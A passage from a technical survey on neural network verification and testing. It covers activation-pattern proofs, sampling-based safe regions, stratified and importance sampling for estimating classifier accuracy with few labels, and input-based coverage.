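| on | on | right | 0.5x − 1.5y | "obstacle" if y < x/3 |
| off | on | top | −0.5x − 0.5y | always "no obstacle" |
| off | off | left | 0 | always "no obstacle" |

In the bottom triangle, the score is x − y, which must be positive because h₁ is on. This proves the network's answer for all of the infinitely many inputs in that triangle. In the right triangle, the same formula gives the score everywhere, but the network reports an obstacle at (1, 0) and none at (1, 0.5). Inputs that share an activation pattern can therefore receive different answers, unlike the members of a Bremen equivalence class.

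A pattern can be useful without fixing every neuron. If h₁ is off, the score is −0.5h₂, which cannot be positive, so the answer is "no obstacle" whether h₂ is on or off. This pattern fixes only h₁ and covers half of the square.

Deeper layers divide the regions further. The original network's second layer has two neurons, which divide the right triangle into three pieces and leave the other triangles whole. Gopinath and colleagues prove that a pattern defines a convex region with flat sides if, for each neuron it fixes, it also fixes every neuron that feeds into that one. A pattern that fixes only neurons in a later layer usually defines a union of several such regions.

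*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (2019) uses these regions to turn a question about one complicated network into a series of questions about affine functions. The series can be very long, because each additional neuron can double the number of patterns and networks can have tens of thousands of neurons, as *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) notes. With an input of 784 pixels, a first layer of 256 neurons can produce all 2^256 patterns, or about 10^77.

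Regions this small also contain very little data. Gopinath and colleagues studied a network from ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to turn to avoid a collision. They proved properties for 3,600 patterns that fix the neurons in all the preceding layers, taking about a minute per proof. Together these patterns covered 5,532 of 384,221 labelled inputs, or about one and a half inputs per proof.

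### A pattern shared by a class

Patterns that leave most neurons free can match far more inputs. Gopinath and colleagues find them with a decision tree that splits the inputs by whether particular neurons are on, using the neurons that best separate the network's answers. Each path through the tree is a pattern. In the fifth layer of the ACAS Xu network, one path led to the answer "clear of conflict" and matched 109,417 inputs, or 28% of the data. A solver then proved this answer for a stricter version of the pattern, with more neurons fixed, so the proof covers at most 28% of the data.

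Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, use a simpler method that covers all layers. They run the training images of one digit through the network and count how often each neuron is on. With a threshold δ of 0.99, the pattern fixes a neuron as on if it is on for at least 99% of the images, as off if it is off for at least 99%, and otherwise leaves it free. Lowering δ fixes more neurons and makes the region smaller. They then use the Marabou solver to search for an input that follows the pattern but that the network classifies as a different digit. If the solver shows that no such input exists, this proves that the network classifies every input in the region as the original digit.

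The table adds up their counts for the ten digits in the MNIST test set of 10,000 images.

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 1, the patterns cover nearly all the images but are too loose for most of them to guarantee a digit. For any two digits, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows both patterns. Since the network assigns each input only one class, at most one of the ten patterns can guarantee its digit. At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that a network with four layers of 256 neurons classifies every input that follows the pattern for the digit 1 as a 1. This pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, or 84%, the figure the abstract reports for MNIST.

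Most earlier proofs concern a small ball around a single image, meaning all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe DeepSafe, a tool that aims for larger regions by centring them on clusters of images with the same label. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* that balls with a radius of 0.2 around single images cover none of the MNIST test images. For one image of a 1, the nearest training image of that digit is 0.53 away, while an image that the network misclassifies is only 0.2 away. The comparison puts balls at a disadvantage, because a single pixel with a larger difference places an image outside the ball, and slightly shifting a pen stroke changes many pixels from black to white.

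A region can also combine a ball with an activation pattern. In the 2022 paper, Geng and colleagues took seven images, each with a known misclassified input within a radius of 0.05. When they restricted the ball to inputs that follow the class's pattern, Marabou completed the proof for six of the seven images, even with a radius of 0.3. The misclassified inputs near those six images still exist, but the proof does not cover them because they do not follow the pattern.

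### Freeing unnecessary neurons

A pattern based on frequencies fixes many neurons that the proof does not need. The 2024 paper looks for minimal patterns, in which freeing any fixed neuron would make the proof fail. The most thorough method frees one neuron at a time, calls Marabou, and fixes the neuron again if the proof fails. A faster method frees random groups. Another starts from adversarial examples and keeps a neuron fixed if its state in these examples differs from the pattern, since freeing it might admit a misclassified input. The table shows the results for the digit 1 in the same kind of network, which has 1,024 neurons.

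| Method | Neurons fixed | Solver calls | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies, δ = 0.99 | 745 | 1 | 70.1% |
| Free one neuron at a time | 491 | 745 | 98.6% |
| Free random groups | 559 | 27 | 93.7% |
| Use adversarial examples | 630 | 18 | 85.5% |

If a call exceeded five minutes, the neuron stayed fixed, so even the pattern with 491 neurons may not be strictly minimal.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The starting coverage of 70% conflicts with the 84% in the earlier paper for the same digit and threshold, so the improvement could be 28 percentage points or only 14. The appendix also gives the same results for the digits 2 and 7 as for 0 when neurons are freed one at a time, including a coverage of 98.78%. No whole number of the 1,032 test images of the digit 2 gives that percentage, so the repeated results are probably a copying error. Geng and colleagues also accept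 a pattern as a specification even if the proof holds only for its inputs within a ball around some image. In that case, the share of images that follow the pattern overstates what the solver has proved.

They also estimate that freeing neurons made the regions for the digits 0, 1 and 4 between a million and a billion times larger. They measure each region as a box, whose sides they find by changing one pixel at a time in a central training image until the image no longer follows the pattern. With 784 pixels, a billionfold increase in volume means each side grew by only about 2.7% on average, so the share of test images covered is more informative than the volume.

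Proofs do not yet scale to large networks. For VGG-19, an image classifier, Geng and colleagues estimated patterns for the 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers but could not verify them. The patterns excluded every adversarial example they generated, which is encouraging but does not prove that the patterns exclude all adversarial examples. For the five classes they examined, patterns chosen using adversarial examples covered 23% to 41% of the test images.

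*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that automates the decision-tree approach and can also set thresholds on neurons' values. The tool proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, and this rule covered 78% of the correctly classified fives in the test data. But the rule applies to the last layer, which has one neuron per digit. It requires a value above 2,202.6 for the digit 5 and at most 1,778.3 for every other digit except 9, so it nearly restates that 5 has the highest score. A rule for the digit 2 in the preceding layer covered only 18% of the twos. After 20 minutes, the solver had excluded six of the nine other digits but timed out on the remaining three.

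These proofs also apply only within a box around the training images that follow the rule. If a proof fails, the tool shrinks the region, eventually to a single training image, for which the claim is trivially true.

The tool also extracted rules from CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, to predict when CLIP classifies cars and trucks correctly. Nobody has proved these rules, and the main one did not predict correctness. The reported percentages correspond to 149 test images, of which CLIP classified 100 (67%) correctly. Of the 103 images that satisfied the rule, CLIP classified 69 correctly, which is also 67%.

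### Splitting the input along a neuron's border

The cost of a proof depends largely on how many neurons can be either on or off in the region under examination. Many tools reduce this number by splitting the inputs into smaller boxes, halving the range of one input at a time. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show why this can fail. Their example is a network that computes

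ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x)

for x and y between 0 and 1. The result is the larger of x and y, so it never exceeds 1. A tool that tracks only the range of each neuron finds that both lie between 0 and 1 and concludes that the sum is at most 2. Tracking formulas instead of ranges lowers this limit to 1.5. Halving the range of x again and again brings the limit closer to 1 but never down to it, because the second neuron remains undecided in every box that the line y = x crosses.

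Cutting along that line completes the proof with two subproblems. The second neuron is off where y is below x, so the output is x, and on where y is above x, so the output is x + (y − x) = y. Neither x nor y can exceed 1, so the output cannot either.

Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, makes such cuts automatically. It computes linear lower and upper bounds on a neuron's sum and cuts the input space where these bounds are zero. If the bounds differ, a third subproblem may remain in which the neuron is still undecided. DCut never reports an unsafe network as safe, but it may fail to finish.

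An experiment compared DCut with ReluVal, an established tool that halves input ranges, on ACAS Xu networks with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.5% of the cases. In one extreme case, it verified 64 subproblems where ReluVal needed 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of the cases, because each cut requires solving a linear program. It still took less than ten seconds in about nine cases out of ten. The experiment shows that cutting at a neuron's border is often better than halving an input's range. The comparison did not include the strongest current tools, so whether this would speed them up remains open.

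### Boxes certified by sampling

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the proof with random samples. Its method, ε-ProVe, draws n random points from a box of inputs. It labels the box safe if the network's output satisfies the required property at every point, and unsafe if the output violates the property at every point. Otherwise, it splits the box in half and examines both halves the same way, until the sides reach a minimum length ε.

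The guarantee has two parts, which hold together with probability at least α:

- In each box returned as safe, the inputs that violate the property make up at most a share 1 − R of the volume.
- The safe boxes together have at least ((k − 2)/k)^d times the volume of all safe inputs. Here d is the number of inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and k is the largest whole number for which boxes with sides of at least kε can make up the safe set.

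Each box requires n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m))/ln R samples, where m is at least the number of safe boxes and at least the number of unsafe boxes returned. For a single box, this is the zero-failure bound with 1 − R as the error probability. With α = 0.999 and R = 0.995, about 3,250 samples are enough for 10,000 boxes, and Marzari and colleagues use 3,500. Strictly, m should count every box the method tests, because a bad box could pass any of the tests by luck. But 3,500 samples are enough for about 40,000 tests, so counting every box probably makes no difference to their experiments.

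The second part is very weak because it requires R to be greater than 1 − ε^d. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu and R = 0.995, ε must be above 0.34, so k cannot exceed 2 and the guaranteed volume is zero. The method did far better in practice. For one ACAS Xu network, it returned 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds, covering 97.5% of the domain, compared with a safe share of 99.3% estimated from a million random samples. For a network with two inputs, the method found a safe share of 78.5% in 0.4 seconds, while an exact method took almost four hours to compute a share of 79.1%.

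ε-ProVe makes no use of the network's interior. It may add an output that computes the difference between two existing ones, but it decides everything from sampled outputs, so it is a black-box method. The neuron patterns require more access: checking whether an image follows a pattern is greybox testing, and proving the pattern requires all the weights.

The guarantee also concerns volume, not how often inputs occur in operation. One of the networks steers a robot and has 22 input variables. If each variable stays within 70% of its range in operation, the inputs that occur occupy 0.7^22, or 0.04%, of the volume. A box could then satisfy the guarantee even if the network violated the property on every input that occurs in operation.

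### Adding a proved region to a statistical test

An exact proof avoids this problem because it holds for every input in the region, however the inputs are distributed. Suppose a solver has proved a property for certain patterns, and a tester records 15,000 independent inputs from operation. Of these, 12,000 follow a proved pattern and need no test. The tester checks the other 3,000 and finds no violation. All 15,000 inputs are known to satisfy the property, so at 95% confidence the probability of a violation is below 0.0002. Without the proof, the same 3,000 tests would give an upper bound of 0.001.

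The calculation can also be done in two steps. The estimated probability of the unproved remainder, based on the sample, is 0.20, with an upper 95% limit of 0.205. The 3,000 tests without a violation limit the violation rate within the remainder to 0.001. Multiplying the two limits again gives about 0.0002, but the guaranteed confidence is only 90%, since either limit could be wrong.

Proving a property for one region and testing only the remainder works better when the probability of the proved region is known without sampling. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes an algorithm that proves a property for boxes of inputs and integrates the input distribution over them. If the proved boxes held 99.9% of the probability, 3,000 tests in the remainder with no violations would limit the overall probability of a violation to one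 in a million. The integration requires a formula for the distribution, which may be available for the distance and speed of an approaching aircraft but not for photographs of a railway line.

How much work the proof saves depends on the property. Gopinath and colleagues considered a requirement that ACAS Xu report "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is within a certain range of distances, angles and speeds. The requirement specifies the correct answer, so proving it proves that the network's answers are correct for those inputs. The solver used a layer pattern as an intermediate step, showing that all these inputs follow the pattern and that the pattern guarantees the answer. The proof took 7 minutes with the pattern and 31 minutes without it.

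For an image classifier, the property to prove is usually that the network assigns a given class to every input with a given activation pattern. Checking this for one image takes a single run of the network, which requires very little computation. Most of the effort in a test goes into determining what the image actually shows, and the proof does not reduce that effort. To bound the error probability, the tester still needs labels for all 15,000 images in the example.

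Regions defined by proved patterns can therefore contain misclassified inputs. At δ = 0.99, there were 24 cases of a test image following the pattern of a digit other than its label. If every input with the pattern for 4 is proved to be classified as a 4, then an image labelled 9 with that pattern must be misclassified. Geng and colleagues examined misclassified images that follow another digit's pattern and argue that in many cases the label is wrong, not the network. That is plausible for untidy handwriting, but a person had to look at the images to decide.

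The 2024 paper includes a classifier for breast cancer data, where errors have more serious consequences. Its minimal patterns covered 95.35% of the test cases in one class and 94.37% in the other, which fits 41 of 43 cases and 67 of 71. The classifier was right in 109 of the 114 cases (95.61%). If the proofs hold for the whole patterns, the classifier got all 108 covered cases right, so five of the remaining six must be errors. If any of these five follow the opposite class's pattern, they lie inside a proved region, and the proof would guarantee the wrong diagnosis for them.

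The other unknown is how much operational probability the proved regions contain. The share of test images that follow a pattern estimates this probability only if those images represent real use. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020) estimates the probability of single activation patterns by concentrating samples where the pattern's constraints hold. It does this for a small network and a known input distribution. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) approximates each class of MNIST images by a normal distribution and searches for its most probable patterns in a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. The accuracy of both results depends on the assumed distribution.

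A tool may also leave out difficult regions. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) groups parts of the input space by activation pattern and excludes those where too many neurons remain undecided. In its example of a network that approves loans, the analysis covers 75% of the input space, and the excluded quarter could contain any share of the real applicants.

A tester can measure the share of images that follow a proved pattern while the detector is in use, because the check requires no labels. If 84% of images followed one during the test and only 60% do so on a foggy line, the proof remains valid, but the share that depends on ordinary testing rises from 16% to 40%.

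## Choosing test inputs by their hidden-layer activity

Even when a solver has proved what a network answers across a whole region, people still have to label images to find out whether that answer is correct. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital that wants to know how well a network classifies the hospital's own MRI images, when labeling one may require a biopsy. The hospital can run the network on thousands of images and record its hidden-layer activity, but can get labels for only a few hundred. Several methods use this activity to choose which images to label. Survey statisticians have worked out how to correct an estimate for such a choice, so using hidden-layer activity this way has a firmer statistical basis than using it to set a coverage target.

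### Strata and unequal probabilities

Suppose the tester has a pool of N unlabelled images from operation and divides it into classes, which statisticians call strata. Stratum h contains a share W_h of the pool, and the network misclassifies a share θ_h of its images. The tester labels n_h random images from each stratum, multiplies the observed error rate in each by W_h, and adds up the results. On average this gives the true error rate θ, however the tester distributes the labels, as long as every stratum gets some. If the strata are much larger than the samples, the variance of the estimate is

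Σ W_h² θ_h(1 − θ_h)/n_h.

For n random images from the whole pool, the variance is θ(1 − θ)/n. If the tester instead divides the n labels among the strata in proportion to their size, the variance falls by Σ W_h(θ_h − θ)²/n, so the gain depends on how much the error rates differ between strata. The variance is lowest when n_h is proportional to W_h · √(θ_h(1 − θ_h)), a rule called Neyman allocation.

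The detector in the earlier example misses 31% of the obstacles in a difficult tenth of the images and 1% in the rest, or 4% overall. Neyman allocation assigns 34% of the labels to the difficult tenth. The table shows how many labels each design needs to match the precision of 1,000 labels on randomly chosen images, for this detector and for one that misses 4% in both strata.

| Design | Error rates of 31% and 1% | 4% in both strata |
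|---|---|---|
| Random over the whole pool | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labels in proportion to size | 789 | 1,000 |
| 34% of the labels in the small stratum | 480 | 1,258 |

When the error rates differ this much, the best design saves more than half of the labels. When they are equal, no design saves any, and the uneven one needs 26% more. The tester has to guess the rates in advance, because measuring them would require labels.

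The tester can also give each image i its own probability πᵢ of entering the sample. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator then corrects for the unequal probabilities:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ.

The sum runs over the labelled images, and yᵢ is 1 if the network misclassified image i and 0 otherwise. An image with a 0.01 probability of being selected is weighted by 100 when it is selected, so on average it contributes exactly yᵢ.

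Suppose a pool of 10,000 images contains 1,000 difficult ones. The tester selects each difficult image with probability 0.1 and each of the others with probability 0.01, so about 190 images need labels. If the network errs on 31 of the sampled difficult images and one of the other sampled images, the estimated number of errors in the pool is 31/0.1 + 1/0.01 = 410, or 4.1%. The uncorrected error rate in the sample is 17%. The estimate depends heavily on the single error among the other images. Without it, the estimate would be 3.1%, and with one more it would be 5.1%.

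The signal that determines the selection probabilities doesn't have to be accurate for the estimate to be unbiased. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that uses a model's risk score to decide which online content to review, but never as a label. The method does require every item to have a known probability above zero of being selected. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows what can happen when this requirement is ignored, using conversations that the users themselves had rated. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have.

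### A sample that resembles the pool

Li and colleagues use this theory to reinterpret structural coverage. In ordinary software, they argue, coverage helps because inputs that reach the same part of a program tend to succeed or fail together, and because reaching different parts adds variety. They express both ideas with the law of total variance:

Var(H) = E[Var(H | Z)] + Var(E[H | Z]).

Here H is 1 if the network classifies a random image correctly and 0 if it does not, and Z is anything the tester can observe without a label. A sample that contains every value of Z in the right proportion eliminates the second term. For the detector above, with the stratum as Z, the equation is 0.0384 = 0.0303 + 0.0081. The second term is 21% of the total, so proportional strata need 21% fewer labels.

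The simplest Z is the network's confidence, meaning its highest softmax value. Li and colleagues put the 80% most confident images in one stratum, the next 10% in another and the last 10% in a third, and assign them 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels. This method is black-box, but their main method, cross-entropy sampling, uses the activity of the last hidden layer. It divides each neuron's range into 20 sections, much as k-multisection coverage does, and looks for a sample that fills these sections in the same proportions as the pool. It starts with 30 random images, then repeatedly draws 300 random groups of five and adds the group that brings the sample's proportions closest to the pool's.

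Li and colleagues show that this criterion would amount to maximising coverage if the tester treated all combinations of sections as equally common. In practice, it gives little weight to rare combinations. Two neurons already have 400 combinations of sections, more than the 180 images in the largest samples of the main experiments. The estimate can be accurate even if the labelled images leave many neurons inactive, so it is not evidence that the test exercised the whole network.

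In 20 experiments, the variance of cross-entropy sampling was 0.38 to 0.71 times that of random sampling, so it needed roughly half as many labels for the same precision. The networks included digit classifiers, steering networks and two large ImageNet classifiers. For ResNet-50, one of the ImageNet classifiers, random sampling with 180 labels had a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points, and cross-entropy sampling reduced it to just over two.

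Strata based on confidence did even better on three normally trained digit classifiers, with variances of 0.20 to 0.38 times that of random sampling. Li and colleagues then trained three networks on data in which they swapped the labels of two digits, such as 8 and 0. These networks were wrong about a fifth of the time. The variance with confidence strata rose to 2.9 to 3.8 times that of random sampling, while the variance with cross-entropy sampling stayed at 0.38 to 0.50 times.

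The variance formula explains this failure. A network that has learned to classify every 8 as a 0 does so confidently, so the error rate is probably similar in all three strata. The largest stratum, with 80% of the images, gets only 20% of the labels. With equal error rates, the variance is 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25 times that of random sampling, close to what Li and colleagues measured. The estimate is still correct on average but less precise.

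Cross-entropy sampling has no such guarantee. Li and colleagues estimate accuracy as the share of correct answers in the sample and call this estimate unbiased, but their method favours some images without recording the selection probabilities. The method also compares the sample with the pool one neuron at a time. Suppose two neurons are both on in 45% of the images and both off in another 45%, while in the remaining 10% only one is on, each equally often. A sample taken only from that 10%, half with one neuron on and half with the other, would match the pool for each neuron. The random start makes such an extreme sample unlikely, but smaller distortions can remain.

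### Searching for errors while estimating their number

If the network is accurate, a sample that resembles the pool contains few errors. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, designed DeepEST to find many errors, which developers could use to improve the network, while keeping the estimate unbiased. DeepEST favours images on which an error seems likely. To judge how likely an error is, it can use the network's confidence or two measures of surprise that Kim and others proposed in 2019.

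Both measures compare an image's activation trace, the list of values in one layer, with the traces of the training images. Likelihood-based surprise (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new one and takes the negative logarithm of that density. Distance-based surprise (DSA) divides the distance to the nearest training trace of the predicted class by the distance to the nearest trace of any other class. A DSA above 1 means the image resembles another class more than the one the network chose. For example, distances of 3 and 2 give a DSA of 1.5.

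DeepEST selects its first image at random. After that, it uses the signal with probability 0.8 and picks a random image with probability 0.2. Guerriero and colleagues call this adaptive sampling, but the published weights depend only on the signal, not on which labelled images turned out to be errors. The method divides each result by the probability of selecting that image and averages these corrected estimates over all steps. Since the random picks give every remaining image a probability of at least 0.2/N, an unexpected error among 200 labels raises the estimated error rate by at most about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 in simple random sampling.

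The table shows the number of errors found with 200 labels from pools of 10,000 images, averaged over 30 repetitions. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The numbers in brackets are the mean squared error of the accuracy estimate relative to random sampling, so values below 1 are better than random sampling.

| Network and accuracy | Random | Cross-entropy | DeepEST, confidence | DeepEST, DSA | DeepEST, both |
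|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST, 99.1% | 1.9 | 2.2 (1.1) | 44.6 (1.2) | 30.2 (0.8) | 11.9 (0.1) |
| LeNet5, MNIST, 98.7% | 2.8 | 2.0 (0.4) | 65.1 (1.6) | 37.6 (1.2) | 24.1 (0.1) |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10, 80.7% | 37.9 | 33.8 (1.0) | 106.1 (1.6) | 98.3 (4.7) | 70.8 (0.4) |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, 93.6% | 12.6 | 13.0 (1.1) | 85.0 (7.2) | 16.8 (4.6) | 24.9 (2.0) |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100, 70.5% | 57.3 | 55.8 (1.2) | 131.2 (3.3) | 78.2 (4.2) | 108.7 (1.5) |

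DeepEST with confidence found over 23 times as many errors as random sampling on the digits, but only 2.3 times as many on CIFAR-100. The abstract's claim of 5 to 30 times as many therefore applies mainly to very accurate networks. This variant also estimated accuracy less precisely than random sampling in all five cases. Combining confidence with DSA gave better estimates for three networks and worse estimates for the two VGG16 networks. With only 30 repetitions, ratios between about 0.5 and 2 can easily arise by chance.

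Cross-entropy sampling halved the squared error in only one of the five cases, so this independent comparison does not confirm the general saving that Li and colleagues reported. On CIFAR-100, its estimates also began to diverge from the true accuracy as the number of labels grew from 200 to 800. The error of an unbiased estimate should shrink with more labels, so the selection probably did introduce a bias.

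### Signals from the interior and from the output

The same group compared eight sampling designs in a larger study, *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024). They trained nine image classifiers with accuracies between 57% and 95%, and held out pools of 60,500 digits, 33,500 CIFAR-10 images and 15,000 CIFAR-100 images. Budgets ranged from 50 to 800 labels. The table shows the average number of errors found with 200 labels.

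| Design | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Strata by confidence | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Unequal probabilities by confidence | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| Unequal probabilities by LSA | 25.4 | 63.5 | 110.2 |
| Unequal probabilities by DSA | 24.7 | 65.7 | 97.3 |

Choosing inputs by confidence found the most errors in 243 of 270 classifier configurations, compared with 19 for DSA and 8 for LSA, even though confidence requires no access to the hidden layers.

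The hidden-layer signals, DSA and LSA, were slightly better than confidence for estimating accuracy. DSA gave the smallest error in 112 of the 270 configurations, LSA in 85 and confidence in 73. If all three were equally good, DSA and LSA together would be expected to give the smallest error in 180 configurations, and they did so in 197. The differences between sampling designs were also small. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, most designs estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling, and only DeepEST and a two-stage design did clearly worse. For many testers, the practical benefit is therefore finding more errors with little or no loss of precision, rather than labelling fewer inputs.

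Hidden-layer activity had a clearer advantage in two steering networks. These networks compute an angle and have no confidence value, so LSA was compared with two signals based on how well a separate network could reconstruct the image. LSA gave the most precise estimate in 35 of 60 configurations and found the highest number of large steering errors in 52.

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) repeated such comparisons on 17 language models for code. The models classify whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clones), or whether code has a security vulnerability or technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make it harder to maintain. The best of the 13 designs divides the whole range of a signal into strata and samples at random within each. The table gives its typical error with 200 labels, as a fraction of 1.

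| Task | Random | Strata by confidence | Strata by LSA | Strata by DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Technical debt | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.032 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that signals from inside the network are generally better for estimating accuracy, and signals from its output for finding errors. The table clearly supports the first conclusion only for technical debt. Even there, part of the improvement over random sampling is unrelated to the signals, because the stratified design, unlike the random baseline, cannot select the same item twice. The technical debt pool has only 1,255 items, so avoiding repeats would by itself reduce the error of random sampling from 0.034 to 0.031. For vulnerabilities, it would reduce the error to 0.033, so very little of the improvement could come from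 the signals.

The second conclusion has exceptions too. The most errors came from designs guided by DSA, both for clones (97, compared with 41 with random sampling) and for technical debt (126, compared with 80). Several established designs were also much worse than random sampling. One, which assigns each item a probability proportional to its risk, had an error of 0.28 on vulnerabilities when guided by confidence, eight times that of random sampling.

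### Fewer labels for language models

Surprise measures need the training data, which developers of large language models rarely publish. *AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups the test questions by the model's internal activity. It records the values in a middle layer just before the model produces its first word, reduces their dimensions with principal component analysis, and divides the questions into clusters of equal size. It then selects more questions for labelling from clusters whose results vary more or are still uncertain. Within a cluster, it picks the questions whose confidence values best match those of the whole cluster.

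The test covered question answering, mathematics and programming with open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. AcTracer had a smaller error than all five other selection methods in 26 of 32 settings. For Llama 3 on 3,610 factual questions, its error was 37% lower than that of the best competitor. The main comparison does not include simple random sampling, which had matched or beaten several such methods on image classifiers.

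Using the last layer instead of the middle one reportedly increased AcTracer's error by 22% on average. That figure is uncertain, because the published results for one model, Phi-4, are identical in all eight settings to those of an unrelated experiment in which AcTracer chose questions at random within each cluster. AcTracer normally chooses questions within a cluster deterministically, so many questions can never be selected, and the theory of stratified sampling does not guarantee an unbiased estimate. Choosing at random would restore most of that guarantee, but on one programming test it doubled the error of the estimate for Code Llama.

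*Learning More from Less* (2026) also uses internal representations, in its case to shorten benchmarks. Other recent methods use a second model instead. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) let a smaller model choose which questions to label, and found that this can work well even without first running the model under test. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a second model to estimate where results will vary most. With 70 labels, it reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling, which would need up to 97 labels to match it. Its results were close to those of a perfect Neyman allocation, which suggests that better signals would add little within the same strata.

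### Changed conditions and confident errors

All these estimates apply only to the pool the tester sampled from. Guerriero (2022), in *Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-Based Image Classifiers*, cites a study by Recht and others in which accuracy fell by up to 15% on completely new data. He proposes a cycle in which an automatic check monitors the network in service and people regularly label a fresh sample, because the automatic check takes little effort but can easily give wrong results.

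Strata can help the tester account for some changes in the inputs. If the share of difficult images in the detector example rises from 10% to 30%, the tester can see this without labels and recalculate the error rate as 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.31 = 10%. This works only if the error rates within the strata stay the same. If a dirty lens makes the network miss obstacles in images whose hidden-layer activity still looks ordinary, the shares may hardly change, and the recalculated rate will be too low.

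Signals can also stop predicting errors under new conditions. *Circe* (2026) tested two classifiers that other researchers had trained to recognise a language model's wrong answers from its hidden states. On new answers, the classifiers ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 46% to 58% of the time (guessing would achieve 50%). One failed even on its own training questions, because the answers now came from the model itself instead of a prepared list. In a properly randomised sample, such a failure makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

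Errors are harder to deal with when the network is highly confident or its activity is typical of the training data. Suppose the tester makes 200 draws from 10,000 images, with probabilities proportional to one minus the confidence, and the average confidence is 0.95. An image misclassified with a confidence of 0.9999 then has a chance of about 1 in 25,000 of entering the sample. If it does, it counts as 25,000 errors in a pool of only 10,000 images. The estimate is unbiased only because rare, very large overestimates balance the slight underestimates that occur almost every time. Guerriero and colleagues observed such jumps in the two-stage design whenever the sample included a confident error. In the CIFAR-100 network tested with DeepEST, errors were common even at high confidence.

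As with any uneven split of a test, focusing on suspicious images also means that a run without errors supports a weaker conclusion, because fewer labels go to the ordinary images that make up most of the pool.

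## Partitioning inputs without looking inside the network

Neuron coverage, activation patterns and surprise values depend on a network's weights, so developers have to measure them again after retraining. Two research groups have therefore defined coverage on the inputs instead. They train a separate network to summarise each image in a few numbers and divide the range of those numbers into classes, which stay the same when the network under test changes. A third approach starts with categories that experts propose, such as day and night, and revises them when a test contradicts them.

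### The argument from retraining

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out that developers may train and evaluate a network hundreds of times while tuning its settings. Small changes to layers or weights can greatly change the measured coverage, which invalidates any earlier coverage analysis. Their example compares two networks tested with the same images and an activation threshold of zero. A single image covers nearly every neuron in the network that mostly uses the sigmoid activation function, because sigmoid's output is always positive. Coverage is much lower in the network that mostly uses tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1, even if both networks are equally accurate.

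Byun and colleagues do not measure such changes, but the *DeepXplore* results fit their argument, since the same digits covered very different shares of the neurons in three classifiers. Coverage can also differ between networks that compute the same function. Suppose a ReLU neuron's highest output on the test inputs is 0.1, so it counts as uncovered at a threshold of 0.5. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises that highest output to 1, so the neuron now counts as covered, although the network's answers are unchanged.

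Byun and colleagues also argue that structural coverage can fail to reveal functions that a network lacks. If a network has never learned to recognise fallen trees, it may have no neurons for them, so a test could activate every neuron without including a fallen tree. Guo and colleagues make a practical argument too, noting that many networks run on remote servers, where users see only the answers.

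A coverage figure based on inputs remains valid after the network is retrained because it describes only the test images. The tester has to run all the images again because the old results no longer apply, but does not have to repeat the labelling or the analysis of the images' variety.

Byun and colleagues call neuron coverage and surprise coverage white-box and their own criterion black-box.

### A map learned from the images

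Most combinations of the 784 grey values in an MNIST image look like noise. Real digits differ in far fewer ways, such as slant and stroke thickness. A variational autoencoder is designed to learn these differences from unlabelled images. Its encoder network reduces each image to a few numbers, called latent values, and its decoder network reconstructs the image from them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and pushes the latent values towards independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The designer does not choose which property each latent value represents.

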